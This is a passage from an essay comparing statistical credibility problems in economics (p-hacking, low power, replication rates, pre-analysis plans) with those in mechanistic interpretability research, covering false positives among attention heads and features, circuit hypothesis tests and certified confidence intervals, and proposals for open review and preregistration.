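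Using 0.05 in this formula assumes that the standard errors are correct. Lang's basic model makes the same assumption, and its figure of 10 percent is within the limit. With 0.23 in place of 0.05, the limit rises to about 80 percent, which rules out very little. The dispute is therefore largely about whether economists' standard errors can be trusted.

A post on a statistics blog, *concerns about the z curve method* (2026), warns that inferring true effects from published results is very hard. It requires a very large number of studies or very strong assumptions, and it is even harder using only significant results. The post is about z-curve, but Lang's method also uses only significant results.

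Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, object that few policies have an effect of exactly zero. They think economists should instead ask whether a study found the right direction and whether its result would replicate. Lang had partly anticipated this objection by showing that counting very small effects as zero hardly changed the basic model's estimates.

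Replications could help settle the matter, but the study Lang cites is too small to distinguish between the two estimates. In 2016 Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics and got significant results in 11. About 10 should have succeeded if 41 percent of the original findings were false, and about 12 if z-curve's estimate that 69 percent of significant results would replicate is right.

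### P-hacking and exaggerated effects

Researchers can also produce false findings by p-hacking, or trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. This tends to leave too many t-statistics just above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and too few just below. In 2020 Abel Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes looked for this pattern in more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals. They found that the problem was worst in studies using instrumental variables and, to a lesser extent, difference-in-differences, and less severe in randomized trials and regression discontinuity studies. One possible reason is that instrumental variable estimates are often imprecise, so they are more likely to miss the threshold at first, and researchers can then try many other instruments and control variables.

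Lang found little sign of p-hacking, and even a slight shortage of results just above 1.96. This may be because Lang counted only each article's main results, while Brodeur, Cook and Heyes counted about 32 tests per article. But researchers presumably have the most reason to p-hack their main results, so the disagreement is still puzzling.

Low power also inflates significant estimates, even when the effect is real and the researcher has been honest. At 18 percent power, the true effect is only about 1.04 times the standard error, but an estimate must be at least 1.96 times the standard error to be significant. Any significant estimate in the right direction is therefore at least 1.9 times the true effect.

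Median statistical power can make a field look worse than it is, because some tests have much higher power than others and supply a disproportionate share of the significant results. *Credibility in Economics* reports median power of 7 percent for leading journals in its data, but mean power of about 27 percent across all the estimates.

### Checking the studies themselves

Two large projects published in *Nature* in April 2026 checked individual studies instead of modeling their t-statistics. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026) covers 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023, 79 of them in economics. Teams reran the original code, then tried other reasonable analyses of the same data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between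 2009 and 2018, using data the original researchers had not used.

| Check | Data | Analysis | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Original | Original | 85% in economics and political science |
| Robustness | Original | Changed | 71% in economics |
| Replication | New | Same research question | 42.5% in economics, 49% in all fields |

The first two checks are easier to pass than the third, because an estimate that is wrong by chance may stay wrong under every analysis of the same data. The samples also differ, since the 110 articles were recent and came from journals that require researchers to share their data and code. Their success rates are therefore probably higher than in economics as a whole.

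The robustness rate depended heavily on what the teams changed. Only 45 percent of significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction when the teams measured the outcome differently, compared with 78 percent when they measured the supposed cause differently. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the overall rate might have been lower if every team had been as skilled. The teams also found coding errors in about a quarter of the articles, some of them serious, such as large numbers of duplicated observations or a treatment variable with the wrong labels. Far more published t-statistics fell just above 1.96 than just below, a jump that did not appear in the reanalyses. This supports Brodeur, Cook and Heyes more than Lang.

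The replication rate for economics comes from only 24 papers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 62 percent. The differences between fields were small enough to be due to chance. The drop in effect size across all the fields together is a more reliable result. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Most replications had enough data to detect an effect of the original size, so low power explains few of the failures. Tyner and colleagues caution that a failed replication doesn't prove the original claim wrong, since the people or circumstances may have differed in ways that matter. Both studies may also share the same confounder, so a successful replication doesn't prove the claim right.

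Many studies of natural experiments can't be replicated with new data. The boatlift from Cuba to Miami, for example, happened only once. Lang points out that if a later wave of migration has a different effect, economists can't tell whether the circumstances differed or the first result was due to chance.

### What economists do about it

Economists now often register their randomized trials, announcing them publicly before the results are known. The American Economic Association has run a registry since 2013. Registration makes it harder to hide a trial that found no effect. A pre-analysis plan goes further by fixing the main outcomes and the statistical analysis in advance. Suppose a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the treatment affects none of them. At the 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If the plan names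 one main outcome, the chance of a false result on that outcome is 5 percent.

Some evidence suggests that pre-analysis plans help. In 2024 Brodeur and other economists compared nearly 16,000 test results from published trials. Trials that were only registered showed about as many signs of p-hacking as unregistered ones, but trials with a complete plan showed fewer. Nobody assigned the plans at random, so part of the difference may arise because more careful researchers are more likely to write one. Plans are less convincing for natural experiments, because the data often exist already and the researcher may have looked at them before writing the plan.

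Many leading journals have appointed data editors, who enforce rules on sharing data and check that the code produces the published results. At the 12 journals in the reproduction project, the share of articles with data or code attached rose from 59 percent in 2014 to about 90 percent in 2021–2023. At journals that appointed a data editor, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment. This is a before-and-after comparison, but the timing makes it plausible that the editors were responsible. Data editors can't prevent every mistake, because code that uses the wrong treatment variable can still reproduce the published results.

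Reviewers also routinely ask for robustness checks, much as Leamer wanted. But they rarely see the data and code, so the original researchers largely decide which checks readers see. In the reproduction project, other people chose the checks.

### What interpretability papers disclose

In an audit from May 2026, Lin and Liu looked for statements of identification assumptions in ten well-known interpretability papers that together used four kinds of method. None of the papers had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed some of them, and four stated none.

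They also checked whether papers treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as proof of a causal claim. Five of the ten papers did so fully and three partly. The two that did not were critiques of existing methods.

Two people then independently coded 30 papers, using only their abstracts and basic details such as the title and year. Neither found a section on identification assumptions, which Lin and Liu call their most robust finding. But an abstract would rarely mention such a section even if the paper had one, so this shows only that researchers don't mention their assumptions in abstracts. The evidence about full papers comes from the original ten papers, which Lin and Liu did not choose at random and only one person coded.

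The coders also disagreed often. On how well each paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer 57 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for agreement by chance, which here would be about 42 percent:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers treated a score as proof, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

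Some of the coding seems harsh. Lin and Liu record no test that could have refuted the claims in Wang and colleagues' paper on GPT-2 Small's circuit for indirect objects. But Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. The audit is better evidence that researchers leave assumptions scattered or unstated than that they never test them.

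Lin and Liu propose that a paper should state whether its claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching activates no dormant pathways, and that the difference in logits captures the behavior. This would take researchers little effort and give reviewers specific claims to challenge. Lin and Liu acknowledge that it could become a formality. Experience in economics suggests that it would not be enough, since many economists who carefully defend their instruments still generalize from compliers to everyone.

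### False positives among heads and features

Stating assumptions also does nothing about chance. Suppose a researcher ablates each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads on a sample of prompts, and tests at the 5 percent level whether each head's average effect differs from zero. The effect on each prompt is exact, but the average over a sample may differ from the average over all prompts of that kind. If no head has any average effect, the expected number of false positives is

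144 × 0.05 = 7.2

A researcher could easily invent a story about how those seven heads form a circuit. With a million features from a sparse autoencoder, the same procedure gives 50,000 false positives.

The researcher can also vary the experiment. With five kinds of ablation, three measures of performance and four sets of prompts, there are 60 ways to test a single head. If the tests were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 95 percent. The tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Because experiments are easy to run, an interpretability researcher can run thousands and publish only the results they like, the habit Leamer criticized in economists.

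But the same low cost makes false findings easier to remove. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For 144 heads, an average effect must then be about 3.6 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. For a million features, it must be about 5.5. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so an effect that was just significant before will pass the stricter test if the researcher uses

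(5.45/1.96)² ≈ 7.7

times as many prompts. Testing a million features instead of one thus requires about eight times as many prompts for each feature. Few economists could make their sample eight times as large, but an interpretability researcher often can.

Researchers can also retest the apparent successes on fresh prompts. Of the 50,000 false positives, about 2,500 would pass a second test at the 5 percent level, 125 would pass a third and 6 a fourth. Features with large real effects would nearly always pass. By contrast, 865 researchers took part in the program behind Tyner and colleagues' replications, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026).

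Retesting a finding on new prompts guards only against errors due to chance, and only if the researcher chooses the analysis before seeing the new results. If a patch works through a dormant pathway, it will probably do so on the new prompts too, just as a replication in economics may share the original study's confounder. Placebo tests on random networks can catch some false findings that would hold up on new prompts.

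### Statistical guarantees for circuits

In 2024 Claudia Shi and colleagues developed formal hypothesis tests for circuits and applied them to six from earlier research. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether the behavior depends on that circuit in particular, and whether every part of the circuit is needed. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand largely passed, while those found in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

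A circuit can also depend on the sample used to find it. In a 2025 study separate from their work on XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues examined a popular search method based on attribution patching. The circuits it found varied considerably when the team drew new prompts, reworded existing ones or changed the method's settings. They recommended reporting this variation, much as economists report standard errors.

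Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides such a measure of uncertainty for a circuit's score. The researcher first defines the estimand, which is the average score over a stated population of prompts and a stated set of interventions. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a 95 percent confidence interval extends no further than

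√(ln 40 / 2n)

on either side of the average. A margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests. But researchers often check their results as they go and stop when they look good, which makes an ordinary interval unreliable.

Asiaee's intervals remain valid however often the researcher looks. The better version works like a series of bets. To test whether the true average could be as low as 0.90, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that each score will be higher than 0.90. If the average really is 0.90 or lower, the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach $20, the researcher can therefore rule out an average of 0.90 or less with 95 percent confidence. Suppose every score is 0.972. At the largest bet Asiaee allows, each score multiplies the gambler's money by

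1 + 0.5 × (0.972 − 0.90) = 1.036

and 85 scores are enough to reach $20.

Asiaee tried the method on circuits for the task with Mary and John. The score was the share of the original behavior restored by patching the circuit's activations into a corrupted run. For a circuit of 13 heads, the average score was 0.972, and 102 samples were enough to show that the average was at least 0.90. A simpler interval that also allows repeated checking required 1,875 samples.

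A circuit of three heads scored 0.964 and needed 110 samples. The method can therefore certify a very small circuit almost as quickly as a larger one, although Wang and colleagues found 26 heads involved in the behavior. It reliably measures how much behavior a circuit restores, but not whether the circuit is a complete explanation. Asiaee draws the same distinction between estimation and identification that economists do.

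The result also depends on which interventions are tested. In a network that recognizes handwritten digits, Asiaee reduced a layer from 512 neurons to 256 and checked how often the smaller network agreed with the original when both were changed in the same way. When each remaining neuron's value had a 10 percent chance of being replaced with its value from another image, the two networks agreed 99 percent of the time. When the chance was 50 percent, agreement fell to 69 percent. A researcher who reported only the first figure would be reporting agreement correctly, but only for the interventions that make the smaller network look better.

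These guarantees apply to one claim chosen in advance. A researcher who tests many circuits and reports the best one still has to correct for the number tested, and Asiaee recommends Bonferroni's method for now.

### Open review and preregistration

Some disagreements between papers come from differences in method, not sample size. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

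Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms at any time after a paper appears. Much of this material is currently scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so readers could see which conclusions a failed experiment would put in doubt. Over time, its users would turn what they learned into guidelines. The proposal is sensible, but it depends on busy researchers volunteering their time, and Lan and colleagues offer no evidence yet that enough of them would.

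Preregistration is another possible remedy, and the November 2026 patching study used it for its replication on new prompts. It suits networks better than economies in one way, because a researcher can write a plan and generate new data the same day. But it is also easier to cheat, because a researcher could secretly run a patching experiment before registering it. The experiment may take a few minutes and leave no public record, whereas nobody could hide a trial in 192 Kenyan schools. A preregistered plan would be more convincing if someone else wrote the test prompts after the researcher submitted the plan.
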